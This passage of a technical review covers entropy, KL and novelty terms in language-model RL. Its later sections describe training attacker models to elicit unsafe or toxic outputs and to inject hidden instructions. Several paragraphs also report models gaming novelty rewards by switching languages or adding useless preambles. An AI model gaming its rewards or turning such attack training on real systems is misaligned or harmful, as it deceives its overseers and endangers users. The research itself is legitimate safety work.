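On hard GSM8K problems, the smaller bonus lowered the success rate with a single attempt but raised it with 128 attempts. The bonus must therefore have spread success over more problems, making some solvable but others less reliably solved. On medium problems, where most of the benefit of extra attempts comes early, plain DPO did better.

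The comparison with token temperature is less decisive. The better bonus was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.02 on the other, and each test used 200 problems, so a four-point lead on the hard ones is at most about eight problems. When both methods used min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top choice, DPO did better on hard GSM8K and Soft Preference Learning did better on hard MATH.

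They also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model overconfident. Larger entropy bonuses reduced the calibration error, eventually below that of the model before DPO, while accuracy stayed similar. But each answer was a single letter, and global and token temperature are the same for a one-token output, so raising DPO's sampling temperature might have reduced the error just as well.

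### A smaller entropy weight can also help

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the same loss but mostly used it to give entropy slightly less weight than an ordinary KL penalty does, which amounts to a negative bonus. They, too, trained a Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, using three random seeds. With α equal to −0.1β, scores rose on all four benchmarks: from 26.4% to 28.8% on GSM8K, from 28.8% to 29.6% on HumanEval, from 31.8% to 32.3% on a test of general knowledge, and from 59.6% to 60.9% on instruction following. The GSM8K gain is about the size of the variation between seeds.

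Diversity changed as the formula predicts. Measured entropy was 1.11 with the negative bonus, 1.32 for DPO and 1.48 with α = +0.1β. The negative bonus generally gave better pass@k on GSM8K, even though more diversity might seem useful there. A positive bonus helped only on HumanEval with more than 100 attempts.

These results are compatible with Soft Preference Learning, which showed gains only on the hardest problems with many attempts. Omura and colleagues averaged over all of GSM8K and chose sampling temperatures separately for each model, which let them add variety at generation time if it helped. Both papers suggest that the weight a KL penalty gives entropy is not always the best, but their results support changing it in opposite directions.

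Separate weights have also helped in simulated robotics. *Residual Policy Gradient* took policies trained to move simulated robots and fine-tuned them for an extra requirement. Using separate weights instead of a KL penalty raised the total reward from 5,419 to 5,488 for a running robot, from 3,864 to 4,401 for a hopping one and from 4,019 to 5,568 for a four-legged one. However, the extra weight is one more setting to tune, and the hopping robot scored highest, at 5,134, without any fine-tuning.

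### Whole outputs and single tokens

Flattening the distribution over whole outputs differs from flattening it one token at a time. Suppose a model begins its answer with "book" or "scarf", each half the time. "Book" always ends the answer, while "scarf" is followed by one of four colors with equal probability. The book answer then has a probability of ½ and each scarf answer has ⅛, even though each choice of token is uniform.

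A token temperature of 2 takes the square root of each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Every next-token choice in this example is already even, so nothing changes. A global temperature of 2 does the same to the probabilities of whole answers. The book's probability of ½ becomes a weight of 0.707, and each scarf answer's ⅛ becomes 0.354. The four scarf answers together then weigh twice as much as the book, so the chance of a scarf rises from ½ to ⅔. Unlike token temperature, which adjusts each next-token choice separately, global flattening favors openings that lead to many different outputs.

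Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show the reverse effect for sharpening, calling the equivalence of the two temperatures a common misconception. If one opening leads to a single output with probability 0.40 and another to two outputs with 0.25 each, squaring gives the first more weight, 0.160 against 0.125. Squaring the openings' own probabilities instead favors the second. Tomihari and Sato give the exact gap between the two methods. For an exponent a and openings followed by distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$, the odds of the first opening differ by a factor of

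$$\exp\big((1-a)\,(H_a(q_1)-H_a(q_2))\big),$$

where $H_a$ is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy. They state the result for sharpening (a above 1), but the same algebra holds below 1. For the scarf and the book, with a = ½, the factor is 2.

Token temperature harms text because it adds randomness everywhere, including where only one token is acceptable. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) examined 100 correct solutions to arithmetic problems at the points where the model was about to write a number. At some of these points, sampling a different number usually led to a wrong final answer. In one solution, the next number was 20, the price of a pair of cleats. Sampling 30 instead led the model to calculate the price as 30 − 20 = 10 and reach a total of 105 instead of the correct 115.

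Soft Preference Learning notes that a global temperature never changes which of two outputs is more likely. That can't fully explain why the paper's models stayed coherent, because in the example with a million nonsense texts, each one remains less likely than the good answer, but together they still outweigh it. And if a model is less sure how to continue after a nonsense token, Tomihari and Sato's formula implies that exact global flattening would favor that token more than token temperature does. The training data is a more likely explanation. The loss compares pairs of written responses, so it doesn't directly reward random strings, and the trained model may never come close to the exact optimum on them.

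### The bonus that most code computes

Reinforcement learning code usually implements a token-level bonus. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, give the common form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

the entropy of the next token, averaged over the |y| positions of a sampled response. Dividing by the length changes the goal, because the entropy of the whole response is the sum over positions. With the sum, a policy can earn more by writing longer responses. *The Illusion of Diversity* uses raw sums in its own sequence-level method and notes that length normalization would define a different quantity.

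A larger difference is in the gradient. The code typically treats the sampled text as fixed and raises the entropy at each position separately. The exact gradient of response entropy also credits a token for the entropy of the tokens that follow it. In the book and scarf example, the token-level bonus has no effect because the two choices are already equally likely. The exact bonus would keep moving probability toward "scarf" until all five answers were equally likely, which would give "scarf" a probability of 80%.

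KL penalties also have sequence-level and token-level versions. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the sequence-level gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios between policy and reference for that token and all later ones, while the token-level gradient uses only that token's log-ratio. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) likewise describes token-level losses as estimating only part of the sequence-level gradient.

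If the code treats both terms this way, training comes to rest at a different policy. After the text s so far, the probability of the next token a is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,e^{Q(s,a)/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where Q(s,a) is the expected reward after writing that token. Where the reward doesn't depend on the choice, this is simply the reference sampled at a token temperature of 1+α/β. Where one token would ruin the answer, as with the price of the cleats, the second factor protects the right one. A task reward therefore makes a token-level bonus safer than a raised sampling temperature, but only at positions that affect the reward.

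The size of the vocabulary makes the rest of the text vulnerable. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, observes that the bonus pulls every token toward the same probability, which raises a huge number of useless tokens along with the few useful ones. He bounds the reward that a policy can lose to this bias by

$$\alpha\left(T\ln V-\ln K\right)$$

for responses of T tokens, a vocabulary of V and K optimal responses. With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, one optimal response and α = 0.01, the bound is about 115, when a correct answer earns 1. So the bound guarantees nothing in that case, though it doesn't prove that the harm occurs. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when fewer were.

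Shen's remedy is to compute entropy only over the model's most likely tokens. The cross-entropy part of a KL penalty has a similar effect, penalizing tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. When developers use an entropy bonus without a KL penalty, as in some versions of RLHF, the reward is the only part of the objective that distinguishes unusual text from gibberish.

Too strong an entropy bonus can make a model worse. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a strong token-level bonus raised entropy at nearly every position and produced largely meaningless text. The paper suggests that one odd token makes the next less certain, and that this effect compounds. In *SCOPE-RL*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.6% on seven math benchmarks with GRPO alone, 51.7% with an entropy bonus of 0.01 and 47.2% with a bonus of 0.05.

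*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that entropy regularization should work on tokens rather than sequences because uncertainty in reasoning is concentrated at a few positions. That is a good argument against a uniform bonus at every position, but it doesn't settle whether a token should also get credit for the entropy of later tokens. *Residual Policy Gradient* compared bonuses with and without later entropy on simulated robots. Counting later entropy raised the average reward from 3,292 to 4,994 for the running robot and from 2,696 to 3,105 for the hopping one, but made almost no difference for the four-legged one. Results varied widely across runs, and the researchers used different bonus weights for the two versions.

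Whether the terms overlap also depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. In KL(π_ref||π), the only entropy is that of the reference, which training can't change. GRPO code that puts the k3 estimator in the loss follows the gradient of this reversed divergence on average, so its penalty doesn't contain the entropy bonus that appears in the usual decomposition.

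## Novelty rewards: memory, meaning and the other outputs in the batch

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty depend only on the current probabilities of the policy and the reference. A novelty reward also depends on outputs the policy has already produced. If a model writes the same question twice, its entropy and KL divergence can stay the same while the second copy earns a lower novelty reward. Hong and colleagues, who use all three terms in red teaming, point out that a policy can stay random and still keep drawing from a small set of prompts it has written before. Neither the entropy bonus nor the KL penalty specifically rewards the policy for finding new ones.

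### Measuring similarity to past outputs

Hong and colleagues use two novelty rewards. One counts word sequences that an output y shares with the memory M:

$$N_{\mathrm{SelfBLEU}}(y;M)=-\sum_n \mathrm{SelfBLEU}_M(y,n),$$

where SelfBLEU is roughly the share of the n-grams in y that also appear somewhere in M. The other compares embeddings φ:

$$N_{\cos}(y;M)=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{y'\in M}\frac{\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')}{\|\phi(y)\|\,\|\phi(y')\|}.$$

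(The paper prints a sum instead of an average. But it also describes the reward as bounded, and a sum over a growing memory would not be.)

Suppose the memory holds only "What is the best gift for a friend?" The question "What is the best cure for a cold?" is about something else, but it shares four of its seven two-word sequences with the first. "Which present should I buy my pal?" means almost the same as the first question but shares none of its two-word sequences. SelfBLEU therefore gives the paraphrase the higher novelty reward, while a reward based on a good embedding model would be higher for the question about colds.

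Embeddings work less well on long texts. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to count kinds of mathematical reasoning by sorting the embeddings of solutions into cells, but most solutions landed in the same cell or neighboring ones. Image comparison has a similar problem. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which trains agents to explore video games, adds a separate reward for new text because a new line of dialogue changes so little of the screen that the image comparison treats the new screen as a near-duplicate.

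A novelty reward can use either the average similarity or the closest match, but the average can miss an exact repeat. If the memory holds an exact copy of an output and 99 texts with zero similarity to it, the average similarity is 0.01, while the closest match has a similarity of 1.

### Entropy without novelty, and novelty without entropy

Two extreme policies show how much entropy and novelty can differ. One spreads its probability evenly over a thousand paraphrases of a single question. The other gives 99% of its probability to one question and divides the rest among 999 questions on other topics, and the most likely question changes with every update.

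We assume that two paraphrases have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and two questions on different topics have 0.2. The table gives each policy's entropy, the average distance between two outputs in the same batch, and the average distance from a new batch to the memory. *GASP* (2026), a paper on coding models trained by self-play, tracks the last measure as "buffer dissimilarity".

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Distance within batch | Distance from memory |
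|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand paraphrases | 6.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One question, new topic each update | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

An entropy bonus strongly favors the paraphrases, and a novelty reward based on embeddings strongly favors the changing topic. Like the entropy bonus, a KL penalty doesn't encourage the change of topic. If the reference gives all thousand topics equal probability, the second policy's KL divergence is 6.8 nats whichever topic is currently most likely.

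Which policy is better depends on which outputs people keep. A red-teaming project that saves every prompt written during training would collect a thousand topics from the second policy. Someone who samples only from the final model would get prompts almost entirely on the last topic.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) describes a related pair of extremes on math problems. A model rewarded for answers that have been rare so far in training could fill a batch with copies of the rarest one. If the model is instead penalized for repetition within a batch, it could give the same set of different answers in every batch.

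### Fixed, fading and lasting bonuses

A novelty bonus of fixed size only changes the reward, so the earlier formula for the best policy still applies. In the example with four answers, a KL penalty alone left the concert ticket at 2.4%, although it was as good an answer as the book or the scarf. The table shows the effect of adding a bonus of 1 for the ticket, with β = 0.5 throughout and all other figures in percent.

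| Added terms | Book | Scarf | Ticket | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the ticket | 51.4 | 30.9 | 15.2 | 2.5 |
| Bonus for the ticket, entropy bonus α = 0.5 | 39.4 | 30.5 | 21.4 | 8.7 |
| Bonus for the ticket and the blank | 44.3 | 26.6 | 13.1 | 16.0 |

The ticket bonus makes the ticket about six times as likely and blank answers slightly less likely, whereas the entropy bonus alone makes both more likely. Combining the two bonuses raises the ticket's probability more than either alone. But a novelty measure based only on rarity would also reward blank answers, making them more common than the ticket.

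A bonus that fades with repetition keeps changing the target. Song and colleagues use

$$\min\left(1,\sqrt{1/N}\right),$$

where N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to that question. Suppose the book and the scarf are so familiar that their bonuses are negligible. The best policy recommends the ticket 15.2% of the time when N is 1, 6.2% when N is 4 and 2.9% when N is 100. In the long run, the ticket returns to the 2.4% it had under the KL penalty alone. A fading bonus can therefore change what the model tries during training without changing the final optimum.

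*GameBoyWorlds* empties the memory at the start of every episode so that the same discoveries earn the same rewards each time.

A reward based on average similarity doesn't fade away. Let the novelty reward be minus the share of remembered answers that recommend the same thing, with weight ν = 1. The policy comes to rest when the memory contains the same mix as the policy itself, which in this example is 50.5% books, 38.5% scarves, 5.0% tickets and 6.0% blanks. This is also the policy that maximizes

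$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac{\nu}{2}\sum_k p_k^2,$$

where p_k is the probability of answer k. The sum of squares is the chance that two random answers match, so the last term has much the same effect as an entropy bonus. Unlike entropy, though, a semantic similarity measure counts paraphrases as near-matches.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) find a similar link between novelty and entropy in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*. They alternately train one model to write harmful prompts and another to respond safely. The prompt writer earns a diversity reward for prompts unlike all its earlier ones, measured by SelfBLEU and embeddings, so the reward changes with each round. In their theory, they replace the record of earlier prompts with the previous round's policy and reward prompts that were unlikely under it. (The printed formula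 has the opposite sign, but their explanation and result fit this version.) They show that the two models' average policies then approach the equilibrium of a game in which the prompt writer has an ordinary entropy bonus. Without that bonus, the prompt writer converges to a single prompt.

### Comparing with the history or with the batch

Counting past answers is practical in mathematics because a model gives few different ones. Song and colleagues found that a base model gives fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even after many samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and added the fading bonus.

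The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the models back to wrong answers too often. Once a checker has rejected an answer, there is little to learn from trying it again. They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus while its count is below four and a negative one after that. This version improved test results across both models and datasets.

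They also tested penalizing each answer by the share of other answers in the batch that match it. The table gives the average number of different answers in a batch of eight, and the token entropy of wrong responses, over two seeds.

| Training | Solved questions | Unsolved questions | Entropy of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 0.096 |
| Bonus from history | 2.27 | 4.86 | 0.103 |
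| Penalty within batch | 2.28 | 5.39 | 0.153 |

The historical bonus led models to solve more training questions, yet it barely changed the variety within a batch. The batch penalty increased that variety, but only on questions the model had not yet solved. Its runs usually ended with better pass@k when k was large. (The higher entropy is uncertain, because the two seeds differed widely.)

A memory can also record mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, group a model's wrong answers to each problem by features of its internal computations. An error that falls into a cluster of size C loses

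$$\min\left(0.1\ln(C+1),\,0.2\right)$$

in reward, with the settings they used for two of their three models. The penalty reaches its cap at seven errors, so a mistake made 700 times costs no more than one made seven times.

They argue against entropy bonuses because a model can make the same mistake in many different wordings. Compared with DAPO, the algorithm they built on, the error memory raised average pass@1 on five math benchmarks by 5.9, 0.9 and 3.6 points for the three models, and pass@128 by 1.5, 1.2 and 4.4 points. In a separate comparison, adding an entropy-based bonus to GRPO raised pass@1 for two of the three models but slightly lowered pass@128 for all of them. These results fit their argument, although the two methods started from different baselines.

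Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare each response with both earlier responses to the same problem and the others in its group. Their reward is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1-\max_{y'\in M}\cos(\phi(y),\phi(y'))\right),$$

so only correct answers can earn it. They add it after GRPO has normalized the rewards, because otherwise it would change the scale of the correctness signal. It also gives the model something to learn from a group in which every answer is correct.

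For Qwen3-1.7B, this reward alone raised average pass@1 on six math benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. A second component, which restarts hard problems from a promising partial solution, raised pass@1 by 0.9 points on its own but lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Using both raised pass@16 by 6.8 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Hu and colleagues suggest that the novelty reward provides a wider choice of partial solutions to restart from.

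### Rewarding the model's own surprise

Curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), the method of Dai and colleagues, needs no stored outputs. It rewards a response of T tokens for being surprising to the model that wrote it:

$$B=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

This is the logarithm of the response's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Dai and colleagues contrast it with the token-level entropy bonus, which is the same whichever token the model picks. But apart from the division by length, surprise adjusts each sample's reward in the same way as an entropy bonus on whole outputs, so without further changes it is not a new kind of regularizer.

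What sets CDE apart is a cap and a schedule. The total reward is

$$r+\omega\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,cB\right),$$

where ω is a weight that falls during training, κ sets the cap and c is a scaling factor. With ω = 1 and κ = 2, a very surprising correct answer earns 1.5 instead of 1, and a very surprising wrong answer earns −0.5 instead of −1. Confident mistakes therefore cost more than unusual ones, but no mistake earns a positive reward.

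Dai and colleagues tested several schedules for the bonus weight on Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks was 48.2% both without the bonus and with a constant weight. It was 48.7% with a linear decline, 49.7% with a cosine-shaped decline, and 50.6% when the weight stayed high early on and then dropped abruptly to zero. Because the best run finished with no bonus in its objective, the gain must have come from the path that training took rather than from a different final optimum.

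A second version of CDE comes closer to using a memory. Dai and colleagues gave PPO several estimators of expected reward, each trained on a different part of the data, and rewarded text on which the estimators disagreed. Disagreement fell as training continued, much as a count-based bonus fades. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% for ordinary PPO to 48.5% with four estimators, and more estimators added little.

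### Rewarding variety within the batch

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that uses a trained classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes score 1. DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward.

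The table shows ablations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Win rates are percentages from an AI judge on general instructions. The last column gives the number of different answers on a diversity benchmark.

| Training | Win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2 | 5.23 |
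| Quality times diversity, with division | 51.6 | 3.35 |
| Quality times diversity (DARLING) | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Quality times new 4-grams | 53.8 | 3.59 |

DARLING kept about as many different answers as the original model while greatly improving quality. Part of its lead over GRPO comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When GRPO also drops that division, DARLING's advantage in win rate shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6, though its advantage in diversity remains large. Multiplying the quality and diversity scores instead of adding them made only a modest difference.

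*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the system prompt to vary a model's responses. Its method, MoDA, trains one model under six numbered roles, with system prompts as plain as "You are role 1". Every role responds to each user prompt, and each response's novelty reward is its embedding distance from the closest of the other five. The six responses can therefore be varied even if each role is quite predictable. Without a role, the model gives the user an ordinary single answer.

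When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different answers before training and 40 afterwards. The trained model's responses were 77% more diverse than the original model's with the same numbered roles, so the roles alone didn't explain the gain. Training with the roles and only a quality reward made responses less diverse than giving the original model the roles without training. Training with only the diversity reward produced the most diverse responses, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

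### Novelty earned by nonsense

New nonsense is easy to generate, so a novelty reward can encourage it. A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough. Hong and colleagues used β = 0.001 and novelty weights of 1. Suppose a string of nonsense is $e^{200}$ times less likely than an ordinary prompt under the reference model. The penalty for that difference is only 0.2, which a modest gain in novelty can outweigh. For tasks in which the prompts had to look like real instructions, they also added a penalty from a gibberish detector.

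A cap limits how much a policy can gain from novelty. Under CDE's cap, a response with a task reward of zero gets no bonus, however surprising it is. But the cap applies equally to useful and useless surprise, so a correct answer can still get a higher reward for odd wording.

Quality gates reward novelty only when an output passes a test, but they don't block kinds of novelty that the test ignores. When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of new 4-grams in math training, they still multiplied diversity by correctness. The model earned novelty rewards by switching languages and adding remarks about how hard the problem was, since neither made the final answer wrong. Average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING with its classifier. Song and colleagues closed a different loophole by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update,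 so that a model could not earn the bonus simply by learning to write unusual answers.

MoDA sets its gate separately for each prompt, using a reward model's scores for five responses from the original model. The threshold is

$$s_{\min}+a\,(s_{\max}-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score and a is a constant. If the scores range from 2 to 5 with an average of 4 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. Such a gate rejects poor answers but doesn't require better ones than before, so MoDA also has a quality reward, a KL penalty and separate penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. When the researchers replaced the gate with a weighted sum of quality and diversity, a low diversity weight brought only a modest gain in variety, and higher weights reduced accuracy when the model used its roles.

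Some loopholes remained despite these safeguards. GLM-4-9B, another open model, learned during training to begin its answers with useless preambles, which its reward model did not penalize. Deleting the preambles raised its quality score on one benchmark from 2.7 to 3.3. On the same benchmark, the embedding diversity of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning step enabled rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but its quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

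## What the red-teaming ablations found

In 2024, Hong and colleagues trained a red-team model with a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards, and tested what the added terms contributed. Their models were very small by current standards, but later work on larger models has tested these terms less systematically.

### The original experiment

The red-team model was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. For the ablations, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more. Another GPT-2 model then continued the text. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how toxic the continuation was. Hong and colleagues trained with PPO, used three random seeds per method and generated 100,000 test prompts.

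They defined quality as the share of all prompts written during training that led to a continuation above a given toxicity threshold. To measure diversity, they drew random sets of 100 successful prompts and used SelfBLEU to compare their wording and embeddings to compare their meaning.

The baseline had only the toxicity reward and the KL penalty. Adding the entropy bonus slightly raised quality and embedding diversity but left SelfBLEU diversity unchanged. Most of the gain in diversity came from the novelty rewards, and the SelfBLEU reward improved both SelfBLEU and embedding diversity. Runs with the entropy bonus and both novelty rewards were the most diverse, at about the same quality as the others.

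Hong and colleagues also tried to make the baseline more diverse without adding any terms. A larger β increased diversity but made the prompts less effective, and no value they tried matched the full stack in both diversity and effectiveness. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as much as 2.0 also increased diversity, but it remained far below the full stack's.

A larger β and an entropy bonus therefore had opposite effects on quality, although both give entropy more weight. One explanation, based on the algebra, is that a larger β also pulls the policy toward the reference model, which was not good at red teaming.

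The entropy bonus had surprisingly little measured effect given its weight of 0.01, ten times the KL penalty's 0.001. Suppose the reference makes one prompt 25 times as likely as another with the same reward. The best policy under the KL penalty alone keeps that ratio, but adding the bonus reduces it to about 1.3. The bonus also weakens the effect of reward differences. If two prompts are equally likely under the reference and one has a toxicity score 0.01 higher, the KL penalty alone makes it about 22,000 times as likely, while both terms together make it only 2.5 times as likely. In a separate test of the weights, results hardly depended on the size of the bonus until it reached 1.0, when quality fell considerably. The small effect means that either training stopped far from the optimum or the diversity measures barely detected the extra randomness.

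Every run included the KL penalty, so the ablation can't show what the penalty contributed or whether the entropy bonus could have replaced it. Hong and colleagues call the gains from the other terms additive. The full combination did outperform its parts, but they don't report whether the separate gains add up to the combined gain.

The results come from all the prompts written during training, so they describe the training history rather than the final model. This favors the novelty rewards, because a model can earn them by changing topic during training.

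In separate tests on models trained to follow instructions, the full method also found more successful prompts than the baselines. Hong and colleagues suggest that better exploration helped, but they didn't repeat the ablation on those tasks, so it's unclear which terms caused the improvement.

### Removing the KL penalty, or adding entropy to it

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test by removing the KL penalty from Hong's method. They reimplemented that method and four others with GPT-2 as both the red-team model and the target, using three seeds. Some runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, removing the penalty left the combined score for toxicity and diversity about the same. Removing both LoRA and the penalty made the score much worse.

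Zheng and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty and LoRA are both necessary, but this comparison suggests that the penalty was unnecessary as long as LoRA was in place. We would also need the result with the penalty and without LoRA to know whether either one is enough. The missing penalty may also have been offset by two terms that the runs kept, an entropy bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty and a penalty for gibberish. Together these do much of what a KL penalty does, since the bonus rewards randomness and the gibberish penalty discourages unnatural text. The result also doesn't show what the KL penalty did in Hong's ablation, which trained two of GPT-2's layers directly instead of using LoRA.

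In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus because they thought the penalty's own entropy term was too weak to prevent entropy collapse when successful attacks are rare.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tested an entropy bonus on a much larger red-team model, with 14 billion parameters. They trained it against GPT-4.1 using GRPO and a KL penalty. The bonus applied only to the first five tokens of each attack and switched off when average token entropy exceeded a cap. They trained one model per setting and sampled eight attacks for each test objective.

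| Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| SelfBLEU overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% |

When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the added variety was mostly superficial. The bonus was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15 made the text incoherent.

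These results differ from Hong's, where the entropy bonus slightly raised quality and had no effect on SelfBLEU diversity. The models, algorithms and forms of the bonus all differ, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. The newer experiment also provides little evidence about whether the KL penalty and the entropy bonus are redundant, because Bullwinkel and colleagues put the k3 estimator in the loss. A penalty implemented that way contains no entropy bonus, so the added one has nothing to duplicate.

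### OpenAI's ablation

A component can also appear useless because another part of the reward is easier to satisfy. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI report an example in their 2024 paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They first generated a varied list of goals, then trained one attacker to pursue all of them.

One part of the reward, the rule-based reward, came from a language model that judged whether the target's response met the specific goal. Another part, the similarity reward, favored attacks close to an example written for that goal. The examples were varied, so imitating them was meant to keep the attacks varied too. In the full method, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and earned a further reward for making each attempt unlike the earlier ones.

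In the ablation on eliciting unsafe responses, the rule-based reward alone did not improve diversity, while the similarity reward improved it significantly. Rewarding differences between attempts increased diversity further but made the attempts slightly less successful. Beutel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, a serious weakness because their other results varied so much between runs.

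Their explanation for the rule-based reward's failure is plausible. They had averaged the reward with a general content-moderation classifier's score, and the attacker learned to satisfy the classifier while largely ignoring the specific goals. In their other task, which involved instructions hidden in material such as web pages, no general classifier could judge success. The rule-based reward, nearly useless in the first task, was the only signal of success in this one, so training couldn't have worked without it.

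Beutel and colleagues also trained three models with Hong's method and compared them with their own. The table gives the results on the unsafe-response task, including the variation across runs where they report it. Style diversity is an embedding measure that excludes differences due to the goals.

| Method | Embedding diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
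| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Hong's method | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Rule-based and similarity rewards | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Plus reward for different attempts | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Plus reward for different styles | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

Hong's method produced more diverse attacks than plain reinforcement learning, but its success rate varied greatly. Beutel and colleagues write that its attacks look "fairly uniform to the human eye".

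Beutel and colleagues gave Hong's method a harder test than the original one. They sampled from the trained models on new goals instead of collecting everything written during training. Their version of the method compared prompts only with the last ten batches, rather than the full history. They also sampled at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, which hides most of the randomness that an entropy bonus adds.

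### Turning the attack reward into a constraint

Novelty and success compete, so a method may look more diverse simply because it gives less weight to success. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, addressed this by comparing methods at similar success rates. Their own method stops maximizing the attack reward and only requires it to reach a chosen average d:

$$\max_\pi\;\alpha H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\nu\,\mathbb{E}[N(y;M)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[r(y)]\ge d.$$

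The algorithm raises the attack reward's weight when the average is below d and lowers it when the average is above d. A similar constraint limits gibberish. DiveR-CT also changes the embedding-based novelty reward, comparing each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbors in the memory instead of averaging over all past prompts. It keeps the entropy bonus and KL penalty at Hong's default weights, so these experiments don't test either term.

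The table compares versions of both methods over three seeds. Higher values in the last three columns mean more diversity. The Vendi scores are rescaled, so they can be below 1.

| Method | Success rate | SelfBLEU diversity | Embedding distance | Vendi score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Hong's method, attack weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
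| DiveR-CT, d = 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Hong's method, attack weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.7, all past prompts | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.7, nearest neighbors | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |

Lowering the attack weight in Hong's method from 1.0 to 0.4 raised SelfBLEU diversity by 0.23, more than switching to DiveR-CT did at the higher success rate. So when an ablation changes the balance between success and novelty, researchers can attribute to a new component a gain that a different weight would have produced. But at matched success rates, DiveR-CT was still ahead on every measure.

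The constraint seems to explain much of that lead. When DiveR-CT measured novelty against all past prompts, as Hong's method does, it had the same success rate as Hong's method at an attack weight of 0.4. Its Vendi score was 0.117, compared with 0.084 for Hong's method. Measuring novelty against nearest neighbors instead raised DiveR-CT's score only to 0.123. SelfBLEU diversity, however, improved only with the nearest-neighbor reward.

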